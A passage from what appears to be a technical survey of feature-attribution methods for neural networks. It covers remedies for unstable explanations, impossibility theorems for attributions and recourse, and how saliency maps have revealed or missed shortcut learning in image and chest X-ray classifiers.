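Different remedies address different causes of instability. Smoothing reduces the effect of curvature, projection discards the gradient components that the data do not determine, and averaging over retrained models evens out the differences between them. A developer can apply some remedies to a trained network, while others require training a new one. A remedy that defeats existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows about the remedy.

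### Smoothing

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy versions of the input, which typically takes 10 to 50 gradient passes. Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only one. They copy the trained network, replace each relu in the copy with softplus_β, and compute the explanation on the copy, while the original network still makes the predictions. They found that a β of around 1 worked well.

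For a network with a single unit, g(x) = relu(wᵀx), the two methods are equivalent. The gradient is w when wᵀx is positive and 0 otherwise, so averaging over noisy copies gives w times the share of copies for which it is positive. If the noise along w follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, then

average of ∇g(x − ε) over the noise ε = ∇ softplus_(β/‖w‖)(wᵀx)

where a smaller β means wider noise. Dombrowski and colleagues have no such proof for deeper networks, but there the two methods give similar-looking maps.

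The lender whose score is 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) shows what smoothing gains and costs.

| Version of the lender | Gradient per feature when x₁ + x₂ = 0.99 | Gradient per feature when x₁ + x₂ = 1.01 | Score when x₁ + x₂ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu (deployed) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| softplus, β = 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| softplus, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With β = 10, the jump in the gradient almost disappears and the score hardly changes. With β = 1 and an approval threshold of 0.5, the copy would refuse an applicant whom the lender approves, so its gradient explains a decision the lender did not make. The acceptable amount of smoothing depends on the scale of the inputs and weights, so β = 1 may be harmless in another network.

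Swapping softplus into a trained network can also greatly reduce its accuracy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, made this change to a ResNet-50 and attacked its gradient maps. The attack hardly changed the maps, but the swap had cut the network's accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. A vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%. A company could keep the original network for predictions and use the softplus copy only for explanations, but those explanations would then describe a network that performs no better than chance.

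The evidence on attacks is more favourable. Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated picture for every explanation method they tried. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing were about equally hard to manipulate, and both were substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed methods.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

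Anders and colleagues, who showed that the training data do not constrain most components of the gradient, propose discarding those components. They estimate the directions in which real data vary near the input and keep only the part of the gradient along those directions. Two networks that agree everywhere on the data manifold therefore have the same projected gradients.

This undoes the trick with the tax field. The manipulated loan model has a gradient of (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) for sex, income and tax. Among real applicants, sex can vary, but income and tax vary only together. Projecting the gradient onto those two directions gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and sex again accounts for 88% of the total.

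The original model's gradient, (0.9, 0.1, 0), projects to the same three numbers, although that model never reads the tax field. Similarly, if a model uses only one of two identical features, projection splits the credit equally between them. Projected explanations can therefore show an auditor how decisions vary among real applicants, but not which fields the software reads.

The amount of computation needed depends on how hard it is to find the directions in which the data vary. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 pictures were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and rebuilds them. Training took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They expect ImageNet to be difficult and to take a lot of computation.

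They also tried an adaptive attack, training networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, and found these maps considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. But these attacks altered the network rather than the input. Projection does not remove curvature along the data manifold. If salary and guarantor vary independently among the lender's applicants, projection leaves the gradient unchanged, including the jump.

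### Limiting the influence of steep gradients

Noisy gradients on the path from the baseline to the input can distort integrated gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, reduce their influence. At each point on the path, their method turns the gradients gᵢ into weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

and divides the change in the score at that step among the features according to these weights. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions still sum to f(x) − f(b). A larger τ makes the weights more equal and the explanation more stable. In the limit, every feature gets the same score whatever the network computes.

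Myana and colleagues report that, with τ = 3 and 200 steps on six ImageNet classifiers, the method was on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best one. But two of their three measures use absolute distances, which make any method with small scores look more stable. On the measure that corrects for scale, the improvement over the next-best method ranged from 1.4 to 13 times, depending on the network.

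The new method still did better than integrated gradients and a closely related method, the only two alternatives tested, when Myana and colleagues attacked all three directly. On two of the six networks, though, the attack changed the new method's explanations less than random noise had, which suggests that the attack did not find the worst case.

The method takes only about 25% more computation per step than integrated gradients, and it scored close to the best alternatives on insertion and deletion tests. A less obvious drawback is that squaring the gradients removes their signs. If the model's score rises steadily from the baseline to the input, every feature gets a positive attribution, even one that counted against the applicant. Restoring the signs made the explanations less stable and lowered their insertion scores on all six networks.

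### Reporting a distribution

None of these methods deals with the variation that comes from fitting the model to different samples of data. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, measure it by drawing random samples of the records with replacement, fitting a new model to each sample and computing SHAP values on the records left out. They report the distribution of each feature's total absolute score, and rank features by

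(1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, m is the median of its non-zero scores and s is the standard deviation. A feature ranks highly if its score is rarely zero, large and consistent.

They tested this on simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, only 10 of which carried information about the label. With a tree-based classifier, a single SHAP run placed five of the ten in its top 12 and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. Ranking over 1,000 refits placed eight in the top 12, and so did ranking over 10. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few refits, although refitting a large network even ten times would take a lot of compute.

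The result describes what models trained on such data tend to use, which helps a scientist choose genes for further testing. A lender explaining a refusal to a loan applicant should instead keep the model fixed and report how much the scores vary across repeated SHAP runs. Neither procedure protects against someone who deliberately alters the input.

### Training the network differently

A developer can also train the network so that its explanations vary less in the first place. *Robust Attribution Regularization* adds a penalty to the training loss for the largest change in integrated gradients that a small change in the input can produce. This generalises adversarial training, which protects predictions by training on worst-case altered inputs. To see the connection, let ℓ be the loss, and attribute its change from the original input x to the altered input x′. By completeness, the attributions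 sum to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). Adding only this sum to the ordinary loss gives

ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x′)

which is adversarial training. Penalising the size of each attribution separately also catches changes that cancel out in the sum. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise describes its own method as an extension of adversarial training.

A simpler option is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends it because smaller weights lower the upper bound on the Hessian. In a ten-layer network, shrinking every layer's weights by 10% lowers that bound by more than two thirds, though the actual curvature may fall by less.

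Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that reducing curvature is not enough. A feature drops out of the top k when a lower-ranked feature overtakes it, so wide gaps between the scores also protect the ranking. Their method, R2ET, minimises

classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps between top-k features and the rest) + λ₂ · (size of the Hessian)

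The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed on top when an attacker tried to change the ranking. It counts the top 8 features for the three tabular datasets and the top 50 for the two image datasets.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| Softplus instead of relu | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
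| Estimated curvature penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET without the curvature term | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 |

The best remedy depends on the data. The curvature penalty helped a lot on images but was slightly harmful on all three tabular datasets, where softplus worked much better. Weight decay made little difference on most datasets. Chen and colleagues report that R2ET retained the models' accuracy.

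Measured stability also depends on the attack. On the ADHD graph dataset, the ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top features when the attack maximised the distance between explanations, but only 45.5% when it targeted the feature ranking. A defence tested only against the distance attack could appear much more effective than it is.

Explanations can be made more stable without reducing the network's accuracy. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, a penalty on the size of the input gradients reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50's gradient maps under attack from 0.61 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to about 2, and raised accuracy from 77% to 84%. Training took about four times as long. A larger learning rate gave similar results, with a sensitivity of 0.10 and 83% accuracy, without the extra training time. In their explanation, large training steps steer the network away from solutions where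 the loss curves sharply as the weights change, which also reduces its curvature with respect to the input.

The accuracy gains may not carry over to larger datasets. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained from scratch on a small dataset, and their ordinary network was probably not well tuned, since changing only the learning rate raised accuracy by six points. The stability gains often did not extend to maps based on attention weights, which transformers use to combine parts of the input.

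### Proving that an explanation cannot move

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given distance can alter a particular aspect of the explanation, whatever attack is used. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) applied this to SmoothGrad. The proof guaranteed nothing useful for two existing variants, but it gave meaningful guarantees on ImageNet for a third, which keeps only the highest-scoring pixels of each noisy map before averaging.

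Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They add random noise to a photograph 100 times, compute a map each time and record whether each pixel is among the top K%. If a statistical test shows that a pixel gets the same label, in or out, more than 75% of the time, they certify that label. Otherwise they leave the pixel unlabelled. For noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15, the certificate covers every change to the picture of length up to

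R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the picture by this distance can reduce the label's share from 75% to no less than 50%, so it remains the majority label. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a single value to change by 0.10, or all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph to change by about 0.00026 each. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks could change every value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a change up to about 120 times the certified radius.

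The certificate covers the majority labels over noisy copies, not the original map, and it does not show that the highlighted pixels matter to the network. Anani and colleagues certified hardly any pixels for integrated gradients or plain gradients over the input pixels. When they computed gradients at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 instead, they certified a large share of the map, because the map was an almost constant grid pattern. In a test with four photographs side by side, these maps did no better than chance at picking out the right one. They still did well on a deletion test, where removing the certified pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, probably because grid-shaped holes damage any picture.

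### Whether stability costs faithfulness

A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but gives no information about the network. Less extreme methods can also gain stability by losing information. If an explanation is meant to report the gradient of a fixed network, making it stable unavoidably loses some information wherever the gradient jumps. The lender's gradients on either side of the kink are 1.41 apart, so by the triangle inequality, any explanation that is the same on both sides has errors that add up to at least 1.41.

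The conflict disappears if the explanation instead describes the whole rise in the model's output from a baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives attributions of (0.500, 0.490) for an applicant at (0.50, 0.49) and (0.495, 0.505) for one at (0.50, 0.51). Both attributions are exact, and they hardly differ.

SmoothGrad has a similar defence against the objection that it explains a smoothed network and not the deployed one. It averages the deployed network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it correctly describes how that network behaves on average around the input, provided the user knows how much noise it added. The defence is weaker when the noisy copies look unlike real data. It doesn't extend to softplus smoothing of deep networks, because nobody has proved that the smoothed network's gradient equals such an average.

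In experiments, making explanations more stable sometimes made them less faithful, but not always. Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad to be among the most stable methods but the least faithful. In the comparison by Myana and colleagues, SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six networks, and on two of them it was less stable than integrated gradients once scale was taken into account. Myana and colleagues' own method improved stability with almost no loss on the insertion and deletion tests, although those tests are also flawed. Retraining the network also avoids the conflict, because the explanation is still the exact gradient of the network in use. But it doesn't help an auditor who must judge a network that someone else has already trained.

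### Using an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations at all when the stakes are high. Any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful fields. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. But rearrest is hard to predict from any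 data, so this result is little evidence that interpretable models would be as accurate on tasks where complex patterns carry most of the information.

Rudin also argues from the Rashomon effect that when many models are equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and finding one can take a great deal of computation.

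An interpretable model can still mislead. Anyone can read the weights of the loan model with the tax field, but its discrimination remains hidden. A list of rules can also be unstable, since the prediction for a defendant and the reason for it may change on the defendant's birthday.

Interpretable models are most feasible when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful fields. Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that large tables can sometimes be reduced to this size, because models refitted on only the selected features performed about as well as models using every feature. A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model if it also trains a less interpretable one and compares their errors on held-out applicants.

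The choice is harder for photographs, sound and free text, where a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. A person can read the final comparison, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

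## What no attribution method can guarantee

Three theorems published in 2022 show that no method can satisfy the following requests in general, though each theorem has exceptions. An auditor may want a SHAP score to show which way the output would move if a feature changed. A loan applicant may want advice that always helps and is always similar to the advice a near-identical applicant gets. A company may want the most accurate explanation method.

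### Reading a model's behaviour from its scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(b), with the average of f over the baseline in place of f(b) when the baseline is a whole dataset, as in SHAP.
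- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Both properties sound harmless, and researchers often cite them as reasons to trust a method. But together they fix the scores of any such sum:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This score depends on the value of fⱼ at the input and on its average over the baseline, not on whether fⱼ is rising or falling at the input.

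The proof uses this gap. We can choose any behaviour near the input, continue the function outside that range with a straight line, and adjust the line's slope until the baseline average produces any score we want. For example, the table gives points for two credit models that use only income and follow straight lines between those points.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
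| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP both give income a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models. Yet a little more income helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B. Taking the gradient, a simpler method, distinguishes the models, because the gradient at the applicant's income is 1 for A and −1 for B.

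Any rule for interpreting the attributions has to treat A and B alike. If the rule gives the answer "rises" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The same holds, by the theorem, for any two behaviours near the input if the rule has to work for every model that shows one of them.

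The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input, with some baseline values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include those used in the construction, which have the chosen behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size include such models.

An auditor should therefore not infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero score that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a 2021 paper on cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion did not affect the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem concerns continuous features, so it does not strictly cover criteria that a trial either applies or drops. But the inference can still fail for such criteria,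 because a criterion that raises the measured benefit in some combinations and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the score and the slope have opposite signs for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The signs differ more than a quarter of the time when the baseline values average zero but lie fairly far from it. If n = 2 and the baseline is instead the single point 0.9, they differ only about 1% of the time.

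They also tested networks trained in the ordinary way, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

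Part of this failure probably comes from the experiment's rule for interpreting the scores, under which a high score counted as evidence that raising the feature would increase the output. For a linear model with weight w, integrated gradients gives w(x − b), which is negative when w is positive and the feature's value x is below its baseline b. Many inputs fall below a baseline set at the average of the data, but none fall below one set at the minimum, and integrated gradients did generally do better with the minimum. Someone who knew the baseline could divide by x − b and recover w. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every way of interpreting the scores.

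### Advice that always helps and never jumps

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat an attribution as advice about which way to change the features. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever the person could succeed by making some change within reach, the attribution points towards such a change. It may point towards any of them, and its length does not matter. They call a method robust if its attributions are continuous, meaning that they never jump as the features change. This is a weaker form of stability than the strict definition, which requires a fixed limit L.

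The conflict arises even with one feature. Suppose a lender offers small unsecured loans and large secured ones but refuses everything in between. On a suitable scale, it refuses amounts between −1 and 1, and an applicant can change the amount by at most 1.5.

An applicant at −0.8 can succeed by asking for less but not by asking for more, which would require a change of 1.8 and is out of reach. The attribution there must therefore be negative. At 0.8 it must be positive, because only asking for more can succeed. A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive is zero somewhere in between, and here that point lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An applicant at that point gets no advice, even though asking for either less or more would succeed.

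A counterfactual explanation switches direction abruptly, without passing through zero. An applicant at −0.01 is advised to ask for less, and one at 0.01 to ask for more. The jump occurs at only one exact amount, but everyone near it has close neighbours who get the opposite advice.

The general theorem is that, for any limit on how far people can move, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both continuous and recourse sensitive. It holds for any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, as long as people can sometimes reach the goal and have not always reached it already. The model can be as simple as f(x) = x² if the goal is to raise the output by a set amount.

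Fokkema and colleagues also give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all produced flat maps that gave the user no useful direction, although darkening the background would have helped.

Some models avoid this conflict. Suppose the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Then the difference between a person's features and the nearest approved input is continuous and always offers recourse. The lender whose score is 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) has a convex approved region, because it approves everyone with x₁ + x₂ of at least 0.5. A deep network's approved region may not be convex.

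For other models, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise recourse and suggest listing several options instead of one. In the loan example, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 would see both moves. The list still gains or loses an option at −0.5 and 0.5, but similar applicants no longer get opposite advice. Smoothing the explanation is a poor alternative here, because it removes the jump only by giving someone useless advice.

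### No best method for every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all approximate the network f by a linear function g. Each method minimises the average error of g over altered versions of the input x. The methods differ in how they alter x and in what g has to match.

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
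|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | Gradient of f |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradient of f |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | x plus normal noise | Value of f |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from zero to x | Gradient of f |
| Gradient times input | Points on that line very close to x | Gradient of f |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | x with random sets of features set to zero, weighted differently by each method | Value of f |
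| Occlusion | x altered one feature at a time | Value of f |

Let d be the smallest worst-case error that a linear function can achieve in matching the network over all possible inputs. By the theorem, any linear explanation g, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because, by the definition of d, every linear function is wrong by at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

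For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), the constant function g = 1 matches the score exactly nearby, where the score is flat, but it is wrong by 1 at (0, 0). If both features run from 0 to 1, even the best linear function is wrong by 0.25 somewhere, so d = 0.25.

The theorem alone gives little reason to worry, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from x or contain nothing like real data. If the network is linear, d is 0 and the theorem is trivial. But in experiments the conflict also appeared in ordinary neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly affect the output. When the researchers set them to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random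 noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

No explanation method can be called the best until someone specifies which changes to the input matter, and a vendor can favour its own method by choosing the test. Han and colleagues recommend using a method that would recover the model's weights exactly if the model were linear. For continuous features, this requirement favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME over methods that return each weight multiplied by its input. The requirement is a reasonable minimum, but a method that meets it has shown little about how well it explains a deep network, which is not linear.

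### Whether real models are better behaved

These theorems concern the worst case, and training may seldom produce models that behave so badly. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what someone has to know about a model to set the theorems aside for this reason. They start with all the models an auditor considers possible. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels. This ability is a standard measure of complexity in learning theory.

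By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable. It becomes informative under stronger assumptions, such as small gradients and low curvature. SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative if the trees are shallow.

Even a nearly linear model can defeat the gradient. The function

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

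never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. The slope at one input therefore reveals almost nothing about the rest of the function. The proof works similarly, by changing a model in a tiny region around the input so that its gradient matches the explanation, while its outputs at the sampled points stay the same.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless for auditing unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. A gradient still gives the correct slope at the input where it is computed, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for local explanations in general. But a company that claims its network is well behaved should have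 to show it, for instance by proving a limit on how fast the score can change with the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the retraining example, two equally accurate linear models have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). A ranking that follows the weights is unstable because it reverses between the models. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them, and one that declares a tie is incomplete because it leaves the features unranked. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models as a partial solution, but an average may not describe the model a lender uses.

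### Asking the model a narrower question

Sarpong and Commey attribute many failures to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question first and then answering it by running the model on suitable inputs.

"Which features matter?" is too vague to test. A testable question specifies whose decisions are in question, which feature changes and by how much, what happens to the other features, and how large an effect counts. For the lender with two fields, an auditor could ask whether removing the guarantor would change a decision. The auditor can answer this by running the model four times, with and without the guarantor for an applicant with a full salary and for one with none, but cannot answer it from the gradient's zeros or the Shapley values of 0.5.

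A real lender has too many possible applicants to test them all, but a random sample can show how common an effect is. Suppose an auditor randomly draws 300 approved applications with guarantors, blanks the guarantor field in each and runs the model again. If no decision changes, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that blanking the field would change fewer than 1% of such approvals. This claim requires no assumptions about the network, but it does not rule out rare cases.

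The auditor still has to choose realistic changes. If tax always follows income, changing tax alone tests whether the software reads that field, while changing both tests what would happen to a real applicant with a different income. An attribution can help by suggesting which features to test first.

Ruling out an effect at every value in a range takes more assumptions. Suppose the score cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature. If it changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of length δ, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that n random trials will detect a change with probability

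1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a change where there is none. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, they claim that roughly 20,000 runs detect an effect of 1% more than 90% of the time, with L = 1 and changes of up to 5%.

These figures assume that the largest effect lies well inside the range. If the score rises steadily with a feature, the largest effect is at the edge, and 2ε in the formula becomes ε. With ten pixels, an effect at a corner of the range can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times harder to hit, so reaching the same confidence could take more than 20 million runs. Testing the corners deliberately would find that effect much sooner, but it could miss one elsewhere.

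For some models, an exact solver can find a change within a given range that would reverse a decision, or prove that none exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that turn questions about a model into optimisation problems. Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Since the early 2000s, better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one major class of these problems a thousand to a million times faster, but Vidal and Ferry still consider scaling an important challenge.

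## Using explanations to check and improve robustness

Running a model on altered inputs can answer a narrow question, but someone has to think of the question first. For robustness, an explanation might suggest the question by showing that a network relies on something that won't hold in new data. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which is robustness to changes an attacker chooses, from natural robustness, which is robustness to ordinary changes such as poor lighting. Developers mostly use explanations to check natural robustness, by looking for shortcuts. For adversarial robustness, researchers have asked whether a clear saliency map is a sign of a robust network, and whether training on explanations can make a network robust.

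### Shortcuts that explanations have revealed

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. A network that relies on one scores well on held-out data from the same source but fails on data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that uses statistics of small image patches. Both models recognised horses well. LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's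 horse score and barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse.

The deep network relied on a different shortcut from the famous one, the padding around aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so software pads the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, which computes a heat map for every picture in a class and groups similar maps together. Several distinct groups suggest that the model has several ways of recognising the class, and a person then looks at what each group has in common. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

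Chest X-rays are a more consequential case. In 2020 many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 by combining positive images from one source with negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did the same in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The loss was as large for simpler models, and for networks when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

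Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the diagnosis that the new marker usually accompanied, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

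DeGrave and colleagues noticed a problem from the poor results in Spain, used the maps to identify possible shortcuts, and confirmed them with the swaps. They argue that testing on outside data is not enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For instance, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, and sex may be related to infection in both. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is less well supported than their other findings, since a network that can recognise sex need not use it to diagnose COVID-19.

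Some shortcuts can be found without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one suspected cue, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can separate positive from negative images. They could on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not on three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. But DeGrave and colleagues had trained networks on BIMCV positives combined with negatives from a related source, and those networks also did badly on outside data. Ruling out two cues evidently does not rule out others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models.

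### When nobody suspects the shortcut

The successes above are selected cases, since researchers don't publish the shortcuts that a heat map failed to reveal. A fairer test is to plant a known fault in a network and check whether the heat map reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. The attribution methods gave weight to the background, and their maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.78 to 0.98 to the expected answer. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the expected answer was itself weighted by an attribution of the empty background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a plain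 mask of the background, and VarGrad fell from 0.98 to 0.075.

The methods did worse at revealing wrong training labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the maps for the mislabelled pictures looked so much like those from a network trained on the correct labels (with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99) that nobody could have found the errors by looking at the maps.

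Testers can more easily find a spurious signal when they already know what to look for, as with the sky and the bamboo. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied testers who don't know the signal in advance. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to a single class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to it. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

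If the tester knows about the tag and puts it in the picture, the maps highlight it, but they also highlight it when the network doesn't use the tag. The table shows how similar each method's map of a tagged picture is to a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand: faulty | Hand: normal | Knee: faulty | Knee: normal | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
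| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the tag slightly better than those of the faulty one. An engineer who saw such a map could easily reject a sound network. The background blur was hard to detect with any of the four methods, even for a tester who knew about it, so an engineer could also accept a faulty network.

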